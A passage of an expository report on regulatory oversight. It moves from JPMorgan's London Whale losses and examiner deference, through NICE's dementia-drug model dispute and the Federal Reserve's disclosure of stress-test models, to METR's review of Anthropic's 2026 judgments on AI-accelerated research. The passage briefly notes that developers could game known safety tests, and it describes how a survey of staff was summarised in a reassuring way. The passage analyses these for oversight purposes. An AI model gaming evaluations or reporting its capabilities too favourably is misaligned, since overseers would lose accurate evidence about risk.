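| Loss on such a day | $120 million | $60 million |

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake always halves the measured movement. Under a $95 million limit, the first calculation shows a breach and the second does not.

The task force did not blame the whole fall in VaR on this error. It thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but could not say when it entered the calculation, whether it affected every instrument or exactly how much it lowered the VaR. The unit had expected the new method to lower the figure by 44 per cent anyway. A reviewer could have found the mistake by checking one line of the spreadsheet by hand, though judging the rest of the method would have taken more skill.

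The Senate subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and advisory levels between January and April. In February another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss. A senior risk manager in the unit dismissed the result as "garbage". The wide gap between the two models' results was reason to doubt both, but the unit questioned only the higher loss estimate.

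### What the bank told the public

The unit also valued its own positions each day. Credit derivatives often have no single market price, only a range between buyers' offers and sellers' asking prices, and the bank usually valued its positions near the middle. As losses grew, the London traders chose values closer to the end of the range that made the losses look smaller. By mid-March, a junior trader's spreadsheet showed that this had hidden $432 million of losses. Understating the losses also made back-testing less likely to expose a faulty model.

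Traders at other firms had their own valuations of the same contracts. Some disputed JPMorgan's figures when settling how much collateral each side owed, and the disputed amounts reached $690 million at one point. Others noticed that someone making very large trades was distorting prices, and on 6 April Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal* published stories about Iksil's trades. These outsiders had the expertise to see that something was wrong and a financial reason to complain.

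Dimon called the stories a "tempest in a teapot" on a call with analysts on 13 April. Douglas Braunstein, the chief financial officer, told the analysts that the positions were long-term hedges, that the bank's central risk managers oversaw them and that regulators could see them fully. The bank reported the unit's average VaR for the quarter as $67 million without mentioning that it had changed the model. The Senate subcommittee disputed all three of Braunstein's assurances. For example, the examiners had no data on the individual positions.

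On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the $67 million to $129 million. It also announced a loss of about $2 billion, which grew to more than $6 billion by the end of the year, according to beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes*. The bank still made a record profit for 2012, but it had told investors that a portfolio was under control when its own managers did not understand it.

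### Why the examiners did not stop the trades

The 65 examiners worked for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Senate subcommittee put much of the blame on JPMorgan, which had never properly told the OCC about the credit portfolio and left the portfolio's results out of routine reports. In January 2012 the unit told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but then tripled it. The examiners knew too little about the portfolio to ask about its losses.

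Yet the examiners missed several warning signs. The OCC received the bank's emails about the January breach, including the forecast that a new model would cut the unit's VaR by 44 per cent, but did not follow up. Even without understanding the model, an examiner could have asked what the unit had sold to reduce its risk by so much. Some of the unit's monthly reports stopped arriving early in 2012, and the OCC did not ask for them until newspapers had reported on the trades.

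The examiners had accepted assurances before. In 2010 they criticised the unit for not properly documenting its investment policies and risk limits. Ina Drew, who ran the unit, objected at length. According to an OCC email, she argued that senior management, including Dimon, already knew what the unit was doing and that it had little need for more controls. The OCC did not make sure the bank fixed the problem. After the press stories in April 2012, the examiners again accepted the bank's first explanations.

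The examiners also had trouble getting data. When they asked for details of the portfolio, the bank sent totals too general to be useful. At one point it stopped sending them daily profit figures for its investment bank, a separate division. Braunstein restored the reports, and the OCC's lead examiner recalled that Dimon was angry when he found out. Bank executives once shouted at examiners and called them stupid. The OCC could have ordered the bank to hand over the information, but it mostly tolerated the resistance.

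The inspector general of the Federal Reserve, which supervised JPMorgan's parent company, found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had noticed risks in the unit years earlier and planned to examine it, but never did (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014). Staff left and other work took priority. The New York Fed also did not discuss its concerns with the OCC. The inspector general could not say whether an examination would have uncovered the weaknesses behind the loss.

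### Replies and penalties

The bank admitted mistakes early. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), slides from that July, called the unit's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor and said that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity. The full report, as quoted in the magazine *CFO*, also criticised Dimon, saying he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". In effect, the task force found that he had deferred too readily to his own specialists.

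Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, was one of Dimon's senior executives. *JPMorgan’s London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) called the task force's review an inside job and pointed to the task force's statement that its views on Dimon were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". Gandel's suspicion is reasonable, since the task force was judging its own boss. However, the task force also published details about the model that embarrassed the bank and that no outsider could have found, including the spreadsheet error.

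The bank said in a statement quoted by ABF Journal (2013) that Dimon bore "ultimate responsibility" and had "responded forcefully" once he knew how serious the problem was. The board halved his pay for 2012, from $23 million to $11.5 million. When the Senate report came out, the bank replied that its senior managers had acted in good faith and had not meant to mislead anyone.

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013), the record of the subcommittee's hearing on 15 March, lists Drew, Cavanagh and two of the bank's risk managers among the witnesses. Drew testified that members of the London team had hidden losses and risks from her. Thomas Curry, the head of the OCC, accepted that his agency had missed warning signs. He said it had reviewed its own work and was changing how it supervised large banks.

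In January 2013 the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to improve its controls. JPMorgan Chase (2013) told investors that it was already making many of the changes because its own reviews had recommended them. Regulators fined the bank that autumn.

| Authority | Fine |
|---|---|
| OCC | $300 million |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | £137.6 million (about $220 million) |
| Federal Reserve | $200 million |
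| US Securities and Exchange Commission | $200 million |
| US Commodity Futures Trading Commission | $100 million |

The bank also admitted breaking US securities law, which companies rarely do when they settle. The shareholders, who had already borne the loss, paid the fines too. US prosecutors charged two of the London traders with hiding losses but dropped the case in 2017 because they decided they could no longer rely on Iksil, their main witness.

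### Why supervisors defer to banks

Three years before the loss, the New York Fed had commissioned a study of this kind of failure. Its president, William Dudley, gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access to find out why the Fed had not seen the 2008 financial crisis coming, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

Beim's 2009 report found that supervisors had often been too deferential to banks, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following up on them. They depended on the banks for information and wanted to stay on good terms with the people who supplied it. Inside the New York Fed, staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus slowed and weakened decisions. One person told Beim they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended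 hiring people who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so. The report stayed confidential until the official commission on the financial crisis released it in 2011.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators can come to share an industry's view of the world through ordinary social influence, without bribery or the hope of a job at a bank. People are more easily persuaded by those they see as part of their own group, those of higher status and those they know personally. These influences matter most when a question is so complicated that both sides sound plausible, because the regulator then needs some other way to choose. Kwak's regulator has the same difficulty as Goldman's novice, who must judge between experts without understanding their arguments, but also knows one of the experts socially.

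Kwak acknowledged that cultural capture is hard to prove, because a regulator who agrees with bankers may have absorbed their outlook or may have reached the same view independently from the evidence. The OCC's conduct in 2012 fits his theory, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as examiners having too many documents to read and the bank hiding information. Beim was writing about another agency and an earlier period. He relied on interviews, which are better evidence of how supervisors saw their work than of how often deference led to a bad decision.

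A dispute at the New York Fed suggests that the problem outlasted Beim's report. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined in 2011 as an examiner inside Goldman Sachs and concluded the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change her finding and dismissed her in May 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied her account and said it had dismissed her because of her performance. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica published parts of the recordings in 2014. They let outsiders hear supervisors discuss how hard to press a bank, though they don't show whether she was right about Goldman's policy.

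### The record of close supervision

Losses that examiners prevent don't become the subject of Senate reports, so one large loss doesn't show that examiners do no good. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser tried to measure the benefit in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so the study compared those banks with similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got more attention made safer loans, and their growth and profits were no lower.

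Supervisors who notice a problem still have to make the bank fix it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's own review that April found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings against it, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had been slow to force the bank to fix them. The bank had also responded to a breach of its interest-rate limits by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there. As at JPMorgan, this lowered the reported risk without changing the actual risk.

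The examiners at JPMorgan had access and were permanently based in the building, but they had no calculation of their own to compare with the bank's, and they were too slow to tell the bank that its answers were inadequate. The Federal Reserve now runs its own models in its annual tests of large banks, which gives it figures that a trading unit cannot adjust. Such models are too expensive for an agency to build one for every portfolio. As a cheaper check, the Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate whenever a new model greatly lowers a bank's reported risk. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies will need similar ways to check what those companies tell them.

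Examiners may also find it easier to contradict a bank if they do not work there every day. In 2013 a group of experienced supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore reviewed the OCC's work and advised it to reconsider keeping examiners in the banks' offices. Examiners who move out miss informal conversations in which staff might mention a worry. At JPMorgan they would have missed little, because the clearest warning, the forecast of a 44 per cent fall in reported risk, came by email.

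## Official models opened to challenge: NICE's drug appraisal and the Federal Reserve's bank tests

The Federal Reserve's own models produce figures that banks cannot adjust, but for years banks could not check those figures either. In December 2024, the day before the banks sued, the Federal Reserve promised to open its models. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), now the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, had a similar dispute with a drug company over the model it used to ration dementia drugs. In 2008, a court made NICE release a working copy.

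### Cost per quality-adjusted life year

NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth paying for. The NHS has a limited budget, so money it spends on one drug is not available for other patients' care. To compare treatments for different illnesses, NICE estimates what each one costs per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. On a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death, a year at 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a QALY.

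Suppose a drug costs £1,000 a year, saves £100 of nursing care and raises a patient's quality of life from 0.60 to 0.63. The NHS pays a net £900 for 0.03 of a QALY, which is £30,000 per QALY. The table shows what happens to this hypothetical drug if one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Net cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £900 | 0.03 | £30,000 |
| The drug saves £400 of care | £600 | 0.03 | £20,000 |
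| Quality of life rises only to 0.62 | £900 | 0.02 | £45,000 |

In the 2000s NICE usually approved treatments that cost less than about £20,000 per QALY and wanted a strong case for any above £30,000. A modest disagreement about nursing costs could therefore decide whether patients got a drug. How much the NHS should pay for a QALY is a value judgment, but how much care a drug saves is a question of fact. A company that thinks NICE has that fact wrong needs to see how much the disputed figure affects the result.

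### The read-only model

The Japanese company Eisai makes donepezil, one of three similar drugs that relieve some symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. The drugs cost the NHS about £2.50 a day per patient. NICE recommended them in 2001 for mild and moderate disease. In November 2006 it limited them to moderate disease, so a newly diagnosed patient with mild symptoms would have to get worse before the NHS would prescribe one.

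Academics working for NICE had built the model behind this decision. It projected patients' progress over several years and estimated how long the drugs would delay their move into full-time care. NICE gave Eisai a read-only copy, so the company's economists could inspect the formulas but could not change an assumption and see how the cost per QALY changed. In a model with many linked calculations, reading the formulas reveals some mistakes but does not show which of them would change the answer.

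Eisai asked the High Court to overturn the guidance. The parties listed in Dobbs (2007), *Eisai Limited v The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, include the Alzheimer's Society, a patients' charity, and Shire, which sold one of the other drugs. NICE won on five of the six claims, according to BioCentury's *Eisai, Pfizer neurology news* (2008). It lost on discrimination because the guidance used scores on a short test of memory and thinking to decide who had moderate disease, and the scores could mislead doctors about people with learning disabilities or people who spoke little English. NICE amended the guidance to deal with this. The judge found nothing unfair in the read-only copy, and Eisai appealed on that point.

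### Why fairness required a working copy

Under English law, a public body that consults people must tell them enough to let them respond intelligently. NICE argued that it had done so because Eisai had the formulas and inputs, could build its own model, and could suggest other assumptions for NICE's academics to try. NICE also said that releasing working models would make its appraisals longer and more complicated, and that the academics' work was confidential.

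In May 2008 three Court of Appeal judges ruled unanimously for Eisai. They acknowledged that NICE was unusually open in other ways, but this made the refusal harder to justify, because the model was central to the decision. Without a working copy, a company was at a significant disadvantage in showing that the model was unreliable. It could ask NICE to test particular assumptions, but it would have to guess which ones mattered, and the people it was criticising would run the test.

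The judges accepted that disclosure would take NICE time and money, but ruled that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh fairness, according to Legal Action Group's summary, *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*. Confidentiality was not a strong objection either, since companies taking part in NICE's appraisals already signed agreements to protect confidential material. NICE also required companies to submit working copies of their own models, so it could test Eisai's assumptions, but Eisai could not test NICE's in the same way.

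The court ruled only on what NICE had to show people before deciding, not on whether the model was right or whether patients with mild disease should get the drugs. Judges with no training in health economics could rule on this because they needed to understand only what someone can do with a working model but not with a read-only one.

### What happened to the guidance

NICE tried to take the case to the House of Lords, which refused to hear it. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE then accepted that it must give working models on request to the organisations it consults. NICE's chief executive, Andrew Dillon, had said after the ruling that some appraisals would become more complex.

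Eisai and other companies got the model and sent in their comments. NICE considered them and reissued the guidance in August 2009, with the drugs still limited to moderate disease. It extended the recommendation to mild disease in March 2011, after a new appraisal with a new model, and attributed the change to further trials and better information about how the disease progresses and what it costs. Eisai's court victory gave it a fair chance to argue its case but did not immediately change the result. That is some evidence that the old model was more reliable than Eisai had claimed, although the committee that judged the companies' comments was defending its own earlier decision.

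The French drug company Servier also sued NICE, over its osteoporosis drug strontium ranelate, in another case involving confidential material. *A model consultation?*, by the lawyers Dedman and Brasted (2009), treated the two cases together as a guide to balancing confidentiality and disclosure. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010), the Court of Appeal told NICE to decide again because nobody had adequately explained why it should reject favourable results from one group of patients in the drug's trial.

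### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin had been working on a related problem in the United States, where private health insurers also refused to pay for some treatments. They expected people to keep disagreeing about the right principles for rationing care. In the late 1990s they proposed that those a decision went against could still accept it as legitimate if the process met four conditions. They called this "accountability for reasonableness", and NICE adopted it to guide its procedures.

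| Condition | What it requires | NICE and the dementia drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can find out the decision and the reasons for it | NICE published its guidance and reasons but withheld the working model |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs on a limited budget | Value for money qualifies, but a memory test in English was a poor measure for some patients |
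| Revision and appeal | People can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it | An internal appeal failed in 2006, and new evidence changed the guidance in 2011 |
| Enforcement | Some authority makes sure the decision-maker follows the other three | The courts did so once a company sued |

NICE did well by these standards compared with most bodies that ration health care, but the Eisai case exposed a gap in the publicity condition, which concerns reasons. NICE had published its reason, that the drugs cost too much per QALY for patients with mild disease, but a company could not properly test whether the model supported it. The Court of Appeal in effect went beyond the publicity condition by requiring that challengers have the means to test a technical reason as well as a statement of it.

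The relevance condition is harder to judge. Most people would accept that a health service should consider cost, but a patient's family might object that even a small improvement is precious to someone who is losing their memory. Daniels and Sabin answer that fair-minded people can think a decision is wrong and still recognise the reasons for it as relevant. This gives NICE considerable discretion, and probably has to, because no rationing decision will satisfy everyone who is refused treatment.

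### The Federal Reserve's stress test

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Congress told the Federal Reserve to test each year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The Federal Reserve sets out a hypothetical recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and 26 other variables, and uses 21 linked models to forecast each bank's losses and income over nine quarters.

Since 2020 the test results have determined one part of each bank's capital requirement, the stress capital buffer. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Federal Reserve measures it as a percentage of a bank's assets, with risky assets counting for more. To calculate the buffer, the Federal Reserve takes the bank's starting capital ratio, subtracts the lowest ratio in the imagined recession and adds a year of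 planned dividends.

In an invented example, a bank starts at 13 per cent, falls to 9.5 per cent and plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent of its assets, weighted for risk. Its buffer is

13 − 9.5 + 0.5 = 4 per cent.

If the bank has $1 trillion of these weighted assets, the buffer is $40 billion. If the models had forecast a low point of 10.5 per cent instead, the buffer would be $30 billion. The bank could pay the $10 billion difference to shareholders or use it to support more lending. A bank that falls into its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses, so banks care a lot about how the models work.

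From 2019, the Federal Reserve described the general structure of its models to banks and listed the most important variables. It withheld the full equations and their coefficients, the numbers that determine, for instance, how much credit card losses rise with each percentage-point rise in unemployment. Banks could see that a forecast looked too harsh but could not show where it had gone wrong.

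Banks could still ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider a result, and sometimes succeeded. Goldman Sachs won a reduction in its buffer in 2024. In September 2025 the Federal Reserve revised Morgan Stanley's requirement after finding an overestimate of losses on some of the bank's loans, according to American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr supported the revision and said he looked forward to the same willingness to adjust requirements that were too low.

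### The banks' lawsuit and the proposal of October 2025

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced it would seek public comment on its models. The next day the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and other business groups sued the Federal Reserve. Federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. The industry argued that the tests set capital requirements and should go through the same process, as Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve Requests Comment on Proposal to Enhance the Transparency* explains. The court paused the case while the Federal Reserve prepared its disclosures, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025).

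In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the models for comment, along with plans to change some of them. The documents gave the equations, variables and coefficients, and explained each model's weaknesses and the alternatives staff had considered. Under *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve would publish the models every year, invite comments on the imagined recession and on any important change to a model, and answer substantive comments before making the change.

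In a memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, the staff said a change would count as important if it could move any one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1 points in either direction. For a bank with $1 trillion of weighted assets, 0.2 points is $2 billion of capital.

### Barr's objections and Bowman's reply

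Barr, who led bank supervision at the Federal Reserve until early 2025, was the only governor to vote against the proposal. He gave ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He worried most that banks would game the test by arranging their business to do well in it without becoming any safer.

JPMorgan's traders lowered their value-at-risk by changing the model. Banks cannot change the Federal Reserve's model, but once it is published they can buy assets whose risks it underestimates. Suppose the model predicts a loss of 4 per cent on two kinds of loan, but a bank knows from its own records that one kind would lose 8 per cent. The riskier loans pay more interest. If the bank moves $50 billion from the safer loans to the riskier ones, the model will still predict a loss of $2 billion, although the likely loss has doubled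 to $4 billion. Several banks might make the same move, leaving the whole system exposed to one mistake in the model. AI developers who know the questions in a safety test could exploit it in a similar way.

Barr also expected public comment to be one-sided, with banks objecting to every assumption that raised their capital requirements and saying nothing about assumptions that were too mild. He thought the models would become harder to update, because each important change would need a round of comments while banks invented new products. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and copy the official ones. The Federal Reserve could not take the disclosure back if it proved a mistake.

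He thought the weakening had already begun. By his account, the planned changes to the models for loans, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected that changes to its model of banks' income would offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model would rely partly on estimates from the banks, which would have a reason to be optimistic.

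Michelle Bowman, who had replaced Barr as head of supervision, presented the proposal as a matter of due process. In her *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025) argued that banks could not plan properly when their requirements changed unpredictably from year to year, that they had no meaningful way to appeal, and that the public could not examine the test. She was disappointed that the Federal Reserve had acted only when a lawsuit became inevitable. Goldman's and Morgan Stanley's successes suggest that she overstated the lack of appeals, but both banks had to argue without seeing the full models. Another governor, Miran (2025), added that the models had never faced the rigorous testing that publication would bring.

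Bowman did not answer the point about gaming, but the Federal Reserve's staff did in their cost-benefit analysis. They agreed with Barr that disclosure could encourage gaming and discourage new models, and proposed two safeguards. The test would use banks' balance sheets from 30 September, about two weeks before the Federal Reserve published its hypothetical recession, so banks could not rearrange their loans to suit that recession. For trading losses, the Federal Reserve could pick any date in the past year instead of one within a five-month window.

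These safeguards make it harder for a bank to look safe for just one day. They do less to prevent the long-term shift that Barr described, because a bank that knows the equations can gradually move into assets whose risks the models understate. A drawback of the earlier date is that the Federal Reserve will test balance sheets that are three months older. Barr complained, with some justification, that the staff had concluded the benefits outweighed the costs without estimating how much gaming would reduce capital.

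### Do banks adjust to known models?

Nobody has yet seen how American banks behave when they have the Federal Reserve's full equations, so the evidence is indirect. In 2020 the finance professor Marcia Cornett and colleagues compared banks that took the stress test with banks that did not. The tested banks improved their capital ratios more in the quarter from which the Federal Reserve took its data, and the improvement later reversed, as one would expect if they were temporarily boosting their ratios for the test. But the full models were secret at the time, so the study shows that banks respond to a known date and does not measure how much more they would respond if they also knew the equations.

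Falk Bräuning and José Fillat, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reported in 2019 that large banks' portfolios had become more similar since the tests began. That fits Barr's fear that banks would all make the same bet, but it could also mean that weaker banks had sensibly copied stronger ones.

The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages, is a closer precedent. In 2001 their regulator wrote the test into its published regulations, including the equations and coefficients. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in 2015 that the regulator had left the model unchanged as the mortgage market changed, and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The companies kept passing the test until shortly before the government rescued them in September 2008. The failure supports Barr's warning about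 stale models more than his warning about gaming. The regulator could have updated its model, but only by amending a regulation. In its 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve asked for views on writing its own models into regulations, and cited Frame's study as an example of what can go wrong.

Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams showed in a 2023 theoretical paper that secrecy can also do harm, because banks that don't know the model may fear failing the test and avoid loans that would benefit society. Revealing the model removes this fear but lets banks game the test. Which problem is worse depends on how eager banks are to take risks and how much damage a shortage of capital would do. Under Leitner and Williams's assumptions, some disclosure can be the best policy, but they do not specify how much the Federal Reserve should publish.

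The same worry is weaker for NICE, because Eisai could not change what its drug did for patients after seeing the model. A drug company could use a working copy of the model to find the highest price at which NICE would still approve a new drug, which would cost the NHS money but would not conceal a danger.

### The rules at the end of 2026

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027, delaying new ones so that it could calculate them with models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, said this was the stagnation he had predicted. One delay during a change of system is weak evidence about later years, though the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) did use models largely unchanged from the year before. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes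 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Governor Lisa Cook, who voted for the delay, acknowledged that publishing the hypothetical recession early might lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, but thought that frozen buffers reduced this risk for that year.

The governors approved the final rules on 29 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed, as the Federal Reserve's voting record shows. The Federal Reserve will invite comments on its imagined recession every year and base each bank's buffer on the average of two years' results, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn gave more detail in an article by Bao (2026), *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*:

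- The rules closely follow the 2025 proposals, including public comment on important changes to the models.
- Averaging begins in 2028, so that it covers only tests whose models have been through public comment.
- Banks with large trading businesses will face two imagined market crashes each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.
- The Federal Reserve expects buffers to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in total capital.

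The second market crash should make the test a little harder to game, because a bank that protects itself against one crash may be exposed to the other. The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on another revision to its income model, so the dispute about that model continues.

In a speech reported in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025), Barr proposed setting capital requirements separately from the test results and tailoring them to each bank's condition. According to Bao, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the campaign group Better Markets, similarly thinks supervisors should use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would have less to gain from gaming such a test. But the Federal Reserve would still need some way to set capital requirements, and banks would want to see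 and dispute that method too.

### Who gains from an open model

After the October 2025 vote, the banking groups said that anyone would now be able to review the models, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), which one of the plaintiffs publishes. The documents are on a public website, but they describe 21 models in technical detail. A bank with billions of dollars at stake can pay a team to study them for months, while a depositor or taxpayer who would suffer in a banking crisis has too little personally at stake to hire one.

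Eisai had the same advantage. Lord Justice Richards, who wrote the Court of Appeal's judgment, noted that the read-only copy mainly handicapped drug companies. Few patients would have known how to use a working copy. The Alzheimer's Society had lawyers in the High Court, so a charity can take part in such a case, but like Eisai, it wanted wider access to the drugs.

The opposite mistake would have harmed other people. If NICE had approved the dementia drugs because its model was too generous, the money would have come from other NHS treatments. The patients who lost those treatments would probably never have known why, so they could not have complained. The people harmed by a stress test that is too mild are just as hard to identify in advance. When a model is too strict, however, a company knows exactly what it has lost. Opening a model to challenge therefore exposes excessive strictness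 much more reliably than excessive leniency, even if every comment the companies make is correct.

Companies' comments can still help the public. For example, a bank may find an error that makes a model overstate losses, which may make loans needlessly expensive. Academics can also use the published equations, and they have no capital requirement to reduce, though some consult for banks. The Federal Reserve has promised to answer substantive comments from anyone, which gives a campaign group with one good economist a right to a reply it did not have before.

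A public body could get more criticism from the other side by paying independent specialists to look for places where its model is too lenient. NICE could have asked such a team to argue for the patients who would lose treatment if money went to the dementia drugs. The Federal Reserve could ask one to find, before a bank does, a portfolio that looks safe in its published models but would lose heavily in a real crisis.

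## Anthropic's 2026 judgments on whether AI was speeding up its research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wrote the policy it uses to judge whether its models have become dangerous, gathers most of the evidence, and decides what that evidence shows. Banks, by contrast, can comment on the Federal Reserve's stress test but do not set or grade it. In February and August 2026, Anthropic published judgments on whether AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, examined both. It agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it called the evidence for the first judgment inadequate and thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold by the time of the second.

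### Risk reports and thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Since February 2026 it has required the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by the models, and automated research.

For each danger, the policy sets a capability threshold that calls for stronger precautions. For automated research, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and complete logs of its important AI development work. It also lists stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but does not promise to take them alone. It reasons that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to delay its work only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead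 over its competitors.

Automated research is on the list because a model that can do AI research can help build a better model, which can then do more of the research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, gave three reasons to worry. Rapid progress could shift power within and between countries. Models that had developed dangerous goals could use the new technology to pursue them. And AI could improve so fast that all the other dangers arrived at once. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how likely these outcomes were, but the company's best guess was that automated research was the danger most likely to transform the world.

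The July 2026 version of the policy gives two ways to cross this threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that progress reaches double its old rate, AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason, and further acceleration is likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubling the rate requires an 81-fold gain in one year.

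### Who decides

Anthropic's specialists draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and Responsible Scaling Officer Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Both must approve the report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers.

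The Trust has been able to demand an outside review since April 2026. It had not done so by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside review is compulsory if a report covers models that have crossed the automated research threshold and the published version omits important evidence. The executives who decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore help decide whether outsiders must check their work.

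### The survey of sixteen employees

The February report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. The company's tests could no longer show that the model fell short of an entry-level researcher. A score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would have shown that it did, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The tests' designer had chosen the 0.6 threshold by judgment. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in another set. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, but had low confidence in that estimate.

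It therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought this was more likely than not. They said the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and lacked enough knowledge of the organisation to set priorities.

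The employees also estimated how much the model raised their productivity, with answers from 30 to 700 per cent and a median of 100 per cent, or twice as much work. None of them thought that Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor by more than that predecessor had improved on the model before it. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

### METR's objections to the survey

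METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, described how Anthropic had arrived at "none". Five of the 16 respondents had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic had disclosed this when it released the model, but did not mention it beside the survey result in the risk report. According to Anthropic, which had contacted the five, they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

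One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. METR objected that a missing answer should not count as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people said no, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But the company questioned only the employees whose answers implied that the model was dangerous. It didn't ask anyone who had wrongly ticked "unlikely" to reconsider, so the follow-ups could only make the result more reassuring.

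The wording of the survey may have had a similar effect. Employees were told at the start that their answers would help decide whether the model required a higher level of safeguards. The main question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance under 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1 per cent.

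The reviewers also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, so people may now err in the other direction, but the trial showed that sincere and skilled people can be badly wrong about their own work.

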